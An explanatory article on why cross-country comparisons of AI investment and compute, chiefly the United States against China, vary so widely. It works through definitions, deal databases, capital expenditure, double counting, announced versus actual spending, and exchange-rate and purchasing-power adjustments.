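# Why cross-country comparisons of AI investment and compute are so hard to get right

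## What is being compared when countries are ranked on AI

Rankings of countries on AI usually compare either investment or compute. AI investment is the money that investors, companies or governments put into AI over some period. Compute is the computing capacity that developers can use to train or run AI models. Analysts turn either amount into a ratio, most often between the United States and China, and politicians, forecasters and company executives then repeat it, often without defining it.

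The size of the US lead over China depends on what is measured. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts US private investment in AI in 2025 at 23 times China's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. A projection of compute use at the end of 2026 puts the ratio at 8 to 1.

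All three could be correct. The 23 measures the money that private investors put into companies in a single year. The 7 measures where several years' worth of chips physically went, and the 8 is a forecast of who would be using chips at a later date. The closeness of the 7 and the 8 is weak evidence for either, since a count by location and a count by use can be similar by accident.

A national figure for AI investment or compute depends on four choices: what counts as AI, whose money or chips are included, how far along a project must be before it counts, and how each dollar or chip is assigned to a country. Each choice can change the result by a factor of two or more.

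### What counts as AI

AI has no natural boundary. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and a national total could reasonably include a handful of these or most of them. A company that sells chatbots clearly counts as AI, but it is harder to classify a drone maker that uses some image recognition, or a data centre that trains models at night and serves web pages by day.

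Narrowing the definition shrinks one country's total proportionally more than the other's. Counting only investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, raises Stanford HAI's ratio for 2025 from 23 to 1 to about 110 to 1. Both ratios use the same investors, year and database.

Comparing compute raises the same problem, because someone must decide which chips count as AI chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, describes sales data that cover the major chip designers. In January 2026 these were Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Chips that a Chinese company bought from a smaller domestic designer would not have counted toward China's total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only large AI computing clusters, and reports that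 the United States has about 75% of their total performance and China 15%, a ratio of about 5 to 1.

### Whose money, whose chips

Private investors, states and armed forces all pay for AI, but databases of private deals cover only the private investors. This omission is small for the United States. Federal AI contracts and grants came to about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, by Stanford HAI's count, or about $1.7 billion a year, compared with $285.9 billion of private money in 2025 alone. In China, much of the money comes through guidance funds, which the state sets up to take equity in companies, usually alongside other investors. The omission may therefore be large for China, which would make the ratio of US to Chinese investment too high.

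Military spending on AI is even harder to compare. Much AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so a government can record spending on the same software under defence, research or industrial policy.

The American figures have a less obvious gap. In deal databases, private investment means money that outsiders put into a company through venture capital or private equity. Capital expenditure (capex) is what a company itself spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. When Microsoft pays for a data centre out of its own revenue, there is no financing round, so the spending isn't counted as private investment. Simply adding capex to the total would count some dollars twice, because OpenAI, for example, raises money from investors and then rents computing capacity from Microsoft.

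### Announced, committed, spent, installed

Money for AI passes through stages. A company announces a plan, signs contracts, pays the bills and switches the machines on. Years can separate the first stage from the last, and some plans never get that far. Announced sums can also be imprecise. The backers of Stargate, the American data-centre venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, announced a plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029, so an analyst who counts announcements could use either figure.

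Comparisons become unreliable when countries' figures come from different stages of investment, such as planned and completed spending. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compared the $53 billion that the Chinese technology group Alibaba planned to spend over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. Microsoft's total is 1.5 times Alibaba's, but the two cover different periods. Dividing Alibaba's plan by three gives about $18 billion a year, which makes Microsoft's figure 4.5 times as large. Even the annual figures compare planned spending with money already spent.

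Sometimes there are no data for one country at a given stage. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters to chart existing capacity and, separately, planned capacity through 2030. They left China out of the second chart because they had too little information on Chinese plans, which was much better than treating the unknown plans as zero. They described the Chinese figures in the first chart as lower-bound estimates, so a ratio calculated from that chart will probably overstate the American lead.

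### Location, owner or user

A server can be counted toward different countries depending on whether the count is by location, owner or user. Suppose a company registered in Singapore buys a server, installs it in Malaysia and rents it to a firm in China. The server counts toward Malaysia's total by location, Singapore's by owner and China's by user.

Megaspeed is a real example that comes close to this case. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes it as a nominally Singaporean company with deep ties to China. Megaspeed spent $4.6 billion or more on Nvidia servers, which it meant to rent to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. The word "nominally" means that even the nationality of the servers' owner is open to argument.

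Counting by headquarters and counting by territory can give very different results for small countries. In Liu and Turobov's data, companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam has one position by headquarters and four by territory. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of link shows that a government controls the activity.

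The ratio of American to Chinese AI compute is about twice as high when counted by owner as when counted by location. Epoch AI's count by location gives 7 to 1. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner and finds that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held over 70%. That is roughly 14 to 1, even without other American owners. The choice between location and ownership doesn't explain all of the difference, since the two counts also cover different periods and use different records. Epoch AI also leaves smuggled chips out of the owner count, along with any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

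Many questions depend on who uses the compute rather than who owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent almost all of their compute, so a list of owners ranks them near the bottom. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* states that its data cover "ownership, not usage". This limit is most serious for China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips accessed remotely through rented cloud services in other countries probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, a count that misses both includes only a little over half of what Chinese developers can use, and correcting it would nearly halve the ratio.

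China's figure is the smaller number in these comparisons and the denominator of the ratio, so any modest absolute error in it changes the ratio a lot. For example, if "about 10%" is rounded from anything between 9.5% and 10.5%, the ratio of 72% to "about 10%" could be anywhere from 6.9:1 to 7.6:1.

### Units

Two figures can match on all four choices and still differ because one is a flow (an amount per period) and the other is a stock (an amount at a given date). A country that holds 1 million chips in January and buys 500,000 more by December has a flow of 500,000 for the year and, if it scraps none, a stock of 1.5 million at the end.

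Headlines easily confuse stocks and flows because both appear as growth rates. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* describes a stock, the total capacity of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's October 2026 report that new capacity is doubling every nine months describes a flow, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The two findings do not contradict each other. The period matters even more for the ratio between countries' investment. In Stanford HAI's data, the ratio for private investment is about 5.7 to 1 when summed over 2013 to 2025, compared with 23 to 1 for 2025 alone, because so much of the American total arrived in that final year.

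Spending must also be converted to a common currency, either at the market exchange rate, at which people trade one currency for another, or at purchasing power parity (PPP), the rate that equalises the cost of the same basket of goods in two countries. Suppose, in round numbers, that a dollar trades for 7 yuan, but goods that cost a dollar in the United States cost 3.5 yuan in China. A Chinese programme of 7 billion yuan is then worth $1 billion at the market rate and $2 billion at PPP. The right rate depends on what the programme buys. PPP suits engineers' salaries, which go further in China, while the market rate suits imported chips, which are bought at that rate.

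The common unit for chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e). A chip's value in H100e is its rated speed divided by that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, with both rated in the same stated number format. The format is the number of bits the chip uses for each number in a calculation. The H100 is rated at about 1,000 trillion operations a second in 16-bit format, so a chip that its maker rates at 400 trillion in that format counts as 0.4 H100e, and a thousand of them count as 400. The Decoder reported that the world had over 15 million H100e in January 2026.

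A count of chips is very misleading unless it is adjusted for their computing power. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% by computing power, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report in the Taiwanese press. The average AI chip in China is therefore about half as fast as the average elsewhere. The adjustment also has a weakness, because it relies on rated speed, which is a chip's theoretical performance.

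### Ranges

Nearly all compute figures are estimates, and careful estimators publish a range with them. If someone estimates 2 million H100e with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 3 million, they believe there is a 90% chance that the true value falls in that range. Emberson gives such an interval as the 5th and 95th percentiles, along with a median. These ranges can be wide. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 has a median of 660,000 H100e and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

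When an estimate depends on several uncertain inputs, analysts usually find its range with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each input and calculates the result. Suppose a country has between 1 and 2 million chips, each worth between 0.3 and 0.5 H100e, with every value in both ranges equally likely. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range of 300,000 to 1 million H100e. Drawing both inputs thousands of times gives a 90% interval of about 380,000 to 860,000. This interval is narrower because it excludes the most extreme tenth of the results, which occur only when both inputs are very low or both are very high. The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, so an analyst who took both from the same over-optimistic source would need a wider range.

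### Who uses the figures

Legislators hear these comparisons as evidence, as in the hearing at which Chan testified. Officials also have to work with them when administering export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools, chiefly to China. Under a recent rule, companies seeking a licence to sell chips there must certify that the sale will not reduce the supply for customers in the United States. That is a claim about national quantities of chips, and the think tank IFP, which has proposed a method for checking it, points out that the rule contains none.

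Forecasters rely even more on compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028 because of, "in a word: compute". Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow its most advanced AI development, and bases much of the case on a compute advantage of 9 to 1. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published two weeks later, gives the United States "roughly seven times as much compute capacity as China". It is unclear from that sentence whether he is counting the chips each country houses, owns or uses.

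Companies have a stake in how countries are ranked. Anthropic holds that America and its allies start from "a position of great strength" and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has lobbied to sell more chips to China, has said that "China is right behind us". Blablová and Rahman (2025) quote that remark in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* and partly agree, because Chinese hardware has been closing the gap on several measures of computing power and data transfer. But they do not expect China to overtake the West on compute, because major bottlenecks remain.

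## Private investment: what deal databases count and miss

Stanford HAI put private investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion for American AI companies and $12.4 billion for Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. Both totals are sums of funding deals in a database run by Quid, a commercial data company, rather than figures from tax records, company accounts or official statistics. The database misses a lot of AI spending in both countries, but it misses a larger share of China's.

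### From company profiles to a national total

The appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the method. Quid holds profiles of over 8 million companies around the world. Its deal records come from Capital IQ, a financial database, and it fills the gaps from Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups. Getting from there to a national total takes five steps:

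1. Quid searches company descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". A company that matches counts as an AI company.
2. It keeps the companies that have received more than $1.5 million in funding.
3. It assigns each company to a country by its headquarters.
4. It adds up the year's private financing deals, such as venture capital and private equity rounds. Acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings go into a broader total, called corporate investment.
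5. Deals of undisclosed size stay in the count of deals but add nothing to the sum of money.

The keyword search counts all of a company's funding round or none of it, so it includes the full round of a robot maker with one AI product and excludes any company whose profile lacks all four terms. Start-ups have a reason to put "AI" on their websites, so the search probably counts too many companies in both countries. It is hard to tell from the published totals whether the overcount is larger in one country than in the other.

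The $1.5 million threshold applies to the total a company has raised over the years, not to each deal, so a $500,000 round counts if the company has raised enough in other rounds. The main text counts from 2013 and the appendix from 2015, but this hardly matters for the ratio. Even if every excluded company had raised the full $1.5 million in 2025, it would take more than 800 of them to increase China's total by 10%, and Quid found only 161 newly funded Chinese AI companies that year.

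Deal databases that assign investment by company headquarters don't account for where the money comes from. If a Japanese or Emirati fund invests in a Californian company, the investment counts as American. If a Chinese start-up moves its headquarters to Singapore, its later funding no longer counts toward China's total. The effect of moves to Singapore is limited, because Stanford HAI records only $1.8 billion of private AI investment there for 2025. Even if all of that were counted as Chinese, the ratio of US to Chinese investment would fall only from 23 to about 20.

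Deals with undisclosed amounts could matter more. Quid recorded 5,505 private AI deals worldwide in 2025, and 324 of them had no published amount. Stanford HAI does not state how it treats these deals, but its average deal size implies that they count as zero in the worldwide total. The average it reports, $66.5 million, equals the total of $344.7 billion divided by the 5,181 deals with a known amount.

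It isn't known how many of the 324 deals were Chinese. If all of them were, and each was of average size, China's total would nearly triple and the ratio would drop to about 8 to 1. That is far too extreme, since 86% of the deals with known amounts were under $50 million. If all 324 were Chinese but were worth $10 million each, the ratio would be about 18 to 1. The totals also leave out any deals that neither Capital IQ nor Crunchbase recorded, and there is no way to tell from the totals how large that gap is.

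It is also unclear which deals count as "private". The appendix defines a private placement as a sale of new shares or debt to a select group of investors, so some of the $285.9 billion may be loans. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), a Tencent News report, describes how Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares (about $10 billion) in August 2026 and promised to spend all the proceeds on AI. That sale might count as private investment under the appendix's definition, but it probably wouldn't under the main text's description, which gives venture capital and private equity as examples. The decision whether to count this one sale could change China's 2026 total by an amount close to its entire 2025 total.

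A few very large deals account for much of the American figure. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 makes up 14% of it, if Quid counted the whole sum that year. Without that round, the ratio of American to Chinese investment would be about 20 to 1. Anthropic's $13 billion round in September was larger than China's total for the year. Deals this large make the ratio unstable from year to year. Stanford HAI reports that private AI investment grew by 160% in the United States in 2025 and by 32% in China, which implies a ratio of about 12 to 1 for 2024. The United States also had about 12 times as many newly funded companies as China in 2025 (1,953 against 161).

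Our World in Data (2026) publishes the same series adjusted for inflation with the US consumer price index. The adjustment changes the dollar amounts, so two charts based on identical deals can show different totals for 2025. It does not change the ratio between the two countries in any single year, because both totals are divided by the same number.

### Spending without a deal

When a large company runs its own AI laboratory, the parent covers the costs and there is no deal to record. For example, Alibaba's division for AI research and applications, which includes the Qwen models, lost 13.9 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 and 10.5 billion in the third, according to 饶. That is about $3.6 billion in six months, more than a quarter of the $12.4 billion that Stanford HAI reports for all of China in 2025.

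The database also misses internal spending in the United States, where Google and Meta pay for their own laboratories. But OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside investors, so the database captures much of what they spend.

Stanford HAI warns that its private investment figures omit government money. The amount is small in Europe, where public AI contracts came to about $3.7 billion over 2013–2024, according to Stanford HAI, less than a fifth of Europe's private AI investment in 2025 alone. In China, government guidance funds had put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies by 2023. Some of that may already be in the private totals, because the appendix lists governments among the investors in Quid's data, and a state fund may have joined an ordinary funding round that Quid counted. An analyst who adds an estimate of state funding to the private figure could therefore count some money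 twice.

### What capex shows instead

Capital expenditure is the largest omission from deal databases. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a blog that tracks cloud companies' spending. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also gives a total above $720 billion for the year, nearly three times the level two years earlier.

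Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter, or $7.5 billion at its own conversion rate, according to the financial news site 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan, according to the site's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). The table converts all the Chinese figures at Alibaba's rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Capex, worldwide | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
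|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | about $172 billion | over $210 billion |
| Alibaba | 67.7 billion yuan | 50.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 52.8 billion yuan | 81.4 billion yuan |
| Alibaba and Tencent, in dollars | about $18 billion | about $19.7 billion |
| Ratio | about 10 to 1 | about 11 to 1 |

The American-to-Chinese ratio is about 11 to 1 for capex, less than half the 23 to 1 for private deals. The years differ, but the main reason is that Chinese AI depends more on large companies and less on venture capital. In these six months, Alibaba and Tencent spent about three times as much on capex as private investors put into all Chinese AI companies in 2025, while the four American companies spent about 1.3 times as much as private investors put into American ones.

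The companies' own earnings no longer fully cover this spending, although analysts often say they do. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google, Meta and Alibaba all had negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations. They had to cover the difference with savings, loans or new shares.

The 11 to 1 ratio is also rough because it leaves out TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which publishes no accounts. In 虎嗅网's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026), the commentator Pei Pei guesses that ByteDance's capex in the second quarter was at least on the scale of Tencent's. If the two companies spent the same amount, the ratio for that quarter would fall to under 7 to 1, from about 10 to 1. But a fair comparison would also add more American companies, such as Oracle, which would push the ratio back up.

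The choice of quarter matters nearly as much. The investment bank Jefferies put the combined capex of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent at 126 billion yuan in the second quarter, 95% more than in the first, according to 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026). The four American companies spent about 14 times as much as these three in the first quarter and about 9 times as much in the second. That drop overstates how much China caught up, partly because Tencent paid in advance for AI equipment, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯阿里二季度资本开支超1200亿元 互联网开启AI算力军备竞赛* (2026). Tencent's James Mitchell called the payments in the second and third quarters abnormally high and expects prepayments to decline, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Recent quarters therefore make China look closer to the United States than a full year probably would. Jefferies found that capex grew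 by 30% at the Chinese cloud companies and by 76% at their American peers over the four quarters to June 2026.

Not all capex is for AI. Tencent's total includes land, offices and intellectual property. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter, and much of the rest presumably went on warehouses and delivery. Excluding Amazon's non-cloud spending lowers the ratio for that quarter to about 9 to 1. Pei guesses that at least 80% of Alibaba's and Tencent's capex is for AI, and also counting only 80% of the Chinese capex brings the ratio back up to about 12 to 1.

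Some spending on AI data centres is missing from the capex of the company that will use them. Meta has committed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will then rent them. Other investors pay the remaining $33 billion or so, which will appear in Meta's accounts as rent over many years. Fitzgerald is unsure whether even Meta's 20% will be included in its reported capex. Because capex measures spending on building, it also leaves out researchers' salaries and electricity.

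Company accounts report worldwide capex, which is the most important caveat when comparing countries. According to Stanford HAI, in late 2025 Google announced $6.4 billion for cloud infrastructure in Germany, Microsoft $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, and Amazon over $35 billion for AI and logistics in India by 2030. All of this will count as American companies' capex, although the buildings will be in Germany and India. If a fifth of the four American companies' capex went abroad and the Chinese companies built only in China, the ratio for domestic spending would be about 8.5 to 1 rather than 11 to 1. This is a simplification, since Alibaba also has data centres in other countries.

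### Counting the same money three times

Private investment and capex overlap, and adding cloud contracts to them makes the overlap worse.

Suppose an investor puts $10 billion into an AI laboratory. The laboratory pays it all to a cloud company for computing capacity, and the cloud company spends it all on chips. A deal database records $10 billion of funding, a list of cloud contracts shows $10 billion, and the cloud company reports $10 billion of capital spending. Adding the three gives $30 billion, but only $10 billion worth of chips was bought. In practice the cloud company would keep some of the money as profit and spend some on electricity, so the sum would be less than $30 billion, but still far too high. If the chipmaker then invests part of its revenue in the laboratory, that money is counted again.

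National accounts avoid double counting by including only final purchases, so they count a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought to make it. AI investment totals can avoid it by counting money at only one point in the chain. Capex is the natural choice for measuring how much computing capacity companies are building, and funding rounds for measuring how much outside investors are willing to risk.

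Double counting distorts the ratio between the United States and China as well as their totals, because money passes through more companies in the United States before it is spent on chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from separate cloud companies, whereas Alibaba develops its models and builds its data centres within one group. Suppose $10 billion is spent on chips in each country. In the United States, an investor funds a laboratory, which pays a cloud company, which buys the chips. In China, a single company buys them from its own revenue. Adding funding, contracts and capital spending would give $30 billion for the United States and $10 billion for China, a ratio of 3 to 1, although both bought the same value of chips.

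The overlap is hard to remove afterwards because the entries fall in different years, so an analyst looking at any single year would not see it. In September 2025, OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with the cloud company Oracle, starting in 2027. The contract is worth seven and a half times what OpenAI raised in its March 2025 funding round, so OpenAI will have to pay for most of it out of later funding rounds and revenue. The same computing capacity could therefore appear as a contract in 2025, as Oracle's capex in 2026 and as a funding round in 2028.

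### Announced and spent

The largest figures in public debate are usually announcements. Stargate's $500 billion, for example, is the top of a range that starts at $100 billion. Plans like this can be slow to turn into payments. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle is meant to supply 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity for Stargate, but nearly two years after Stargate was announced in January 2025, OpenAI had yet to begin paying under it. The $300 billion also doesn't simply count toward the $500 billion, because the contract is for renting capacity and the announcement was about building it.

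Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $515 billion on ordinary capex in the first nine months of 2026, more than Stargate's upper figure for the whole period to 2029. At their third-quarter rate, they spend as much as Stargate's lower figure about every six weeks.

The European announcements are even further from spending. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, and France announced €109 billion of AI investment. Both totals consist mostly of what private companies and funds said they intended to invest, so neither is a government budget, and finding out how much has been spent would mean adding it up project by project. Quid recorded $4.4 billion of private AI investment in France in 2025 and $20.9 billion in Europe as a whole. The French announcement is at least 25 times the recorded figure for France, and InvestAI is nearly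 10 times the figure for Europe even if a euro is counted as only a dollar. The announcements cover several years and include data centres that would never appear in a deal database, so these gaps don't show that the promises have failed.

Signed commitments are firmer than announcements, but they also far exceed spending. At the end of September 2026, Google had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, about seven times the $132 billion it had spent on capex so far that year. Delivery can be late even when the money is available. Microsoft cut its expected 2026 capex by $5 billion because of delays in capacity that other companies were due to supply.

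Plans can also turn out too low. In January 2026, the four American companies planned to spend a total of roughly $640 billion that year. By October, they expected to spend about $80 billion or more above that. Alibaba had promised to spend over 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure in three years. Its total capex in the second and third quarters of 2026 was 118 billion yuan, or 31% of that sum, compared with 17% at an even pace. Then in November, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that changing rules on computing capacity around the world might lead the company to cut its long-term investment plans.

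## Exchange rates and purchasing power

American capex in the third quarter of 2026 was 11 times Chinese capex with yuan converted at the market exchange rate. At a PPP rate of 3.5 yuan to the dollar, Alibaba and Tencent's spending comes to nearly $38 billion instead of $19.7 billion, and the American lead shrinks to less than 6 to 1. Neither rate suits a budget that pays for both local labour and chips.

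### How statisticians build a PPP

PPPs come from the International Comparison Program (ICP), which the World Bank coordinates. In the round for 2021, 176 economies took part, and their statistical offices priced items from a common list of precisely defined goods and services. The National Bureau of Statistics of China, in *The World Bank Released Results of International Comparison Program 2021*, describes collecting prices for more than 1,000 items from a sample of about 16,000 outlets. The World Bank's *ICP 2021* sets out how statisticians turn such prices into a PPP. Simplified to two countries, the method has four steps:

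1. For each item, they divide the price in one country by the price in the other. If a bag of rice costs 12 yuan in China and $2 in the United States, the result is 6 yuan per dollar.
2. They average these results within a narrow category, such as rice, using the geometric mean. For two numbers, this is the square root of their product, so 4 and 9 average to 6.
3. They combine the categories into one figure, giving more weight to those on which people, companies and governments spend more. They do this once with Chinese spending patterns and once with American ones, then take the geometric mean of the two answers.
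4. They adjust the figures for all countries so that comparing China with the United States directly gives the same answer as comparing them through, say, Japan.

Dividing a country's PPP rate by its market exchange rate gives its price level relative to the United States. China's PPP rate is 3.5 yuan per dollar and its market rate is 6.7, so its prices average about 52% of American ones.

That average covers very different prices. In the World Bank's data for 2021, China's PPP was 4.0 for the whole economy but 7.2 for food and soft drinks. The market rate that year was about 6.5, so food cost slightly more in China than in the United States, although most other things cost much less.

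The PPPs for years after 2021 are less reliable because the World Bank extrapolates them from 2021 prices, adjusting for differences in inflation between countries, according to *International Comparison Program 2021 Global Highlights*. American prices rose faster than Chinese ones, so China's PPP fell to 3.8 in 2022 and 3.6 in 2023. The next full round of prices is for 2024. In June 2026, statisticians from the former Soviet countries were still discussing preliminary results for their region, according to CIS-Stat's *On June 8-10, 2026, a Meeting of specialists from national statistical offices* (2026).

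Even the 2021 figure is open to dispute. Chen, Yu and Guo (2025), writing for the Chinese research group CF40, estimate that consumption per person in China may be about half the American level, whereas it is about a sixth in World Bank data. They suggest that the official PPP overstates Chinese prices. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Chinese consumer prices would then have to be only a third of what the World Bank reports. But if it explains part of the gap, the right PPP for consumer goods is lower than the official one.

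### Why a whole-economy PPP misfits AI

A purchasing power parity (PPP) covers everything in GDP, and household consumption makes up about 55% of GDP on average. That consumption includes groceries and haircuts, whose prices don't measure what a company pays to build a data centre.

The ICP's surveys cover machinery and construction as well as household goods, according to the World Bank, so they include some of what AI companies buy. But the only pay they cover is that of public employees and construction workers. They leave out the salary of a machine-learning engineer at Alibaba, for example, even though salaries are one of the main reasons for using PPP.

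Price gaps between countries are much larger for construction than for equipment. In World Bank figures for 2021, construction prices in North America were 291, against a world average of 100. Machinery was the only component whose North American prices were not above average. One would expect this from trade, because a company in Texas can import a Chinese machine but can't hire a construction crew at Chinese wages.

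Chips are small, valuable and easy to ship, so without trade barriers they would cost about the same everywhere. Export controls can make them more expensive in China than in the United States, because buyers compete for a limited supply and may have to pay middlemen. But other main inputs to AI, such as engineers, buildings and electricity, generally cost less in China.

Chinese-made chips don't necessarily avoid this problem, because a cheaper chip can still provide more expensive computing power. If a domestic chip sells for half the price of an H100 but has only 40% of its rated speed, each unit of computing power costs 25% more than it would with the H100.

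### Pricing each input separately

The solution is to convert each input at its own price:

real effort = sum over inputs of (spending on the input ÷ local price relative to the US price)

The relative price of an input is its price in China divided by its price in the United States, so it is 0.5 if the input costs half as much in China and 1.5 if it costs 50% more. Chinese spending in dollars at the market exchange rate, divided by the relative price, gives what the same inputs would have cost in the United States.

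Suppose a Chinese AI programme costs 100 billion yuan. The market rate was 6.705 yuan to the dollar on December 4, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Yuan Strengthens Against US Dollar to Hit 4.5-Year High*. The table uses that rate, with a PPP rate of 3.5 for everything except chips.

| How the 100 billion yuan is converted | Value |
|---|---|
| All at the market rate | $14.9 billion |
| All at PPP | $28.6 billion |
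| 60% spent on chips, at world prices | $20.4 billion |
| 60% spent on chips, which cost 50% more in China | $17.4 billion |
| 80% spent on chips, which cost 50% more in China | $13.7 billion |

In the fourth row, for example, the programme spends 60 billion yuan, or $8.9 billion, on chips. Dividing that by 1.5 gives $6.0 billion worth of chips at US prices. The other 40 billion yuan buys $11.4 billion worth of labour, buildings and power, for a total of $17.4 billion.

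The last row is below the market-rate figure, so a PPP adjustment can move the estimate in the wrong direction as well as by the wrong amount. This happens when chips take up more than about 73% of the budget if they cost 50% more in China, or more than about 65% if they cost twice as much. If chips cost the same in both countries, the result cannot fall below the market-rate figure.

The chip shares in the table are assumptions, and the right share depends on which spending an analyst is converting. Capex excludes researchers' salaries, so chips make up a larger share of it than of a laboratory's full budget. The market exchange rate is therefore a better approximation for capex than for research budgets.

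Salaries should also be adjusted with their own price ratio. If half of the non-chip money in the fourth row goes to engineers who cost a third as much as in the United States, the total rises from $17.4 billion to $20.6 billion. But this assumes that Chinese and American engineers are equally productive, and it probably overstates the saving on top researchers, whom foreign companies also want to hire. The exact PPP matters less. If it has fallen to 3.3 since 2024, the third row rises only from $20.4 billion to $21.1 billion.

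Applying the same assumptions to the capex of Alibaba and Tencent gives a more useful range than choosing between 11 to 1 and 6 to 1. If 60% of the spending goes to chips at world prices, the American lead is about 8 to 1. If 80% goes to chips that cost 50% more, it is about 12 to 1. Both ratios are still calculated as if all the spending were domestic. Chinese prices don't apply to what a Chinese company spends on building in Malaysia, where it pays Malaysian wages and world prices for chips.

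### Two sets of prices, two ratios

An analyst who prices each input separately must still choose which country's prices to use. The formula values everything at American prices, but the analyst could just as well use Chinese prices and would get a different ratio. Economists call this the index-number problem.

In an invented example, the United States and China use only chips and engineers. A chip costs $30,000 in the United States and 300,000 yuan in China, and an engineer costs $300,000 a year in the United States and 600,000 yuan in China.

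| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Engineers | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Total at US prices | $45 billion | $19.5 billion | 2.3 to 1 |
| Total at Chinese prices | 330 billion yuan | 75 billion yuan | 4.4 to 1 |

The American lead is nearly twice as large when the same chips and engineers are valued at Chinese prices instead of American ones. An engineer costs as much as ten chips in the United States but only as much as two in China. Chinese prices therefore give more weight to chips, of which China has far fewer than the United States, and less to engineers, of whom it has as many.

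Both ratios are valid. The 2.3 ratio uses US prices for both countries' labor and other inputs, and the 4.4 ratio uses Chinese prices. Countries tend to use more of whatever is cheap at home, so each usually looks bigger at the other's prices. The geometric mean of the two ratios is about 3.2 to 1. Official PPPs use the same kind of average, which treats the two countries equally but doesn't match the prices anyone pays.

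Using American prices for every comparison would tend to make poorer countries look too large. The World Bank calls a similar distortion the Gerschenkron effect and avoids methods that give rich countries' prices too much weight.

Whatever prices are used, adding up the value of inputs also treats them as substitutes, so that $300,000 worth of extra engineers makes up for ten missing chips. If a chip shortage is holding a laboratory back, more engineers may help very little, and the 6.7 to 1 ratio for chips could be a better basis for comparing the two countries' AI than either total.

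### PPPs for research and for armed forces

Economists have built specialised PPPs for other sectors where a whole-economy PPP fits badly. *International Comparisons of R&D Expenditure* (Dougherty, Inklaar and colleagues, 2007) did this for research and development (R&D). It compared the prices of R&D inputs in 19 manufacturing industries, in the United States and five other countries, for 1987 and 1997.

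Their R&D PPPs differed substantially from the usual GDP PPPs. They also found that countries' R&D efforts were more similar than the standard measure, R&D spending as a share of GDP, suggests. That measure understates effort in countries where research is cheap relative to everything else, because the same laboratory takes up a smaller share of GDP.

The most useful result for AI is that once Dougherty and colleagues had separate prices for research labour and materials, pricing the other costs separately made little difference. A GDP PPP was good enough for those. An AI version could probably work the same way, with separate prices for chips and engineers and a GDP PPP for the rest. But their numbers can't simply be reused, because they are decades old, cover manufacturing, and do not include China.

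*The Real Military Balance* (Robertson, 2022) uses defence budgets to build military purchasing power parities (PPPs) for 59 countries. Real military spending in China and Russia was well above its value at market exchange rates, and also above its value at GDP PPP. In *Debating defence budgets*, Robertson argues that market exchange rates "dramatically" overstate American military spending relative to other countries'.

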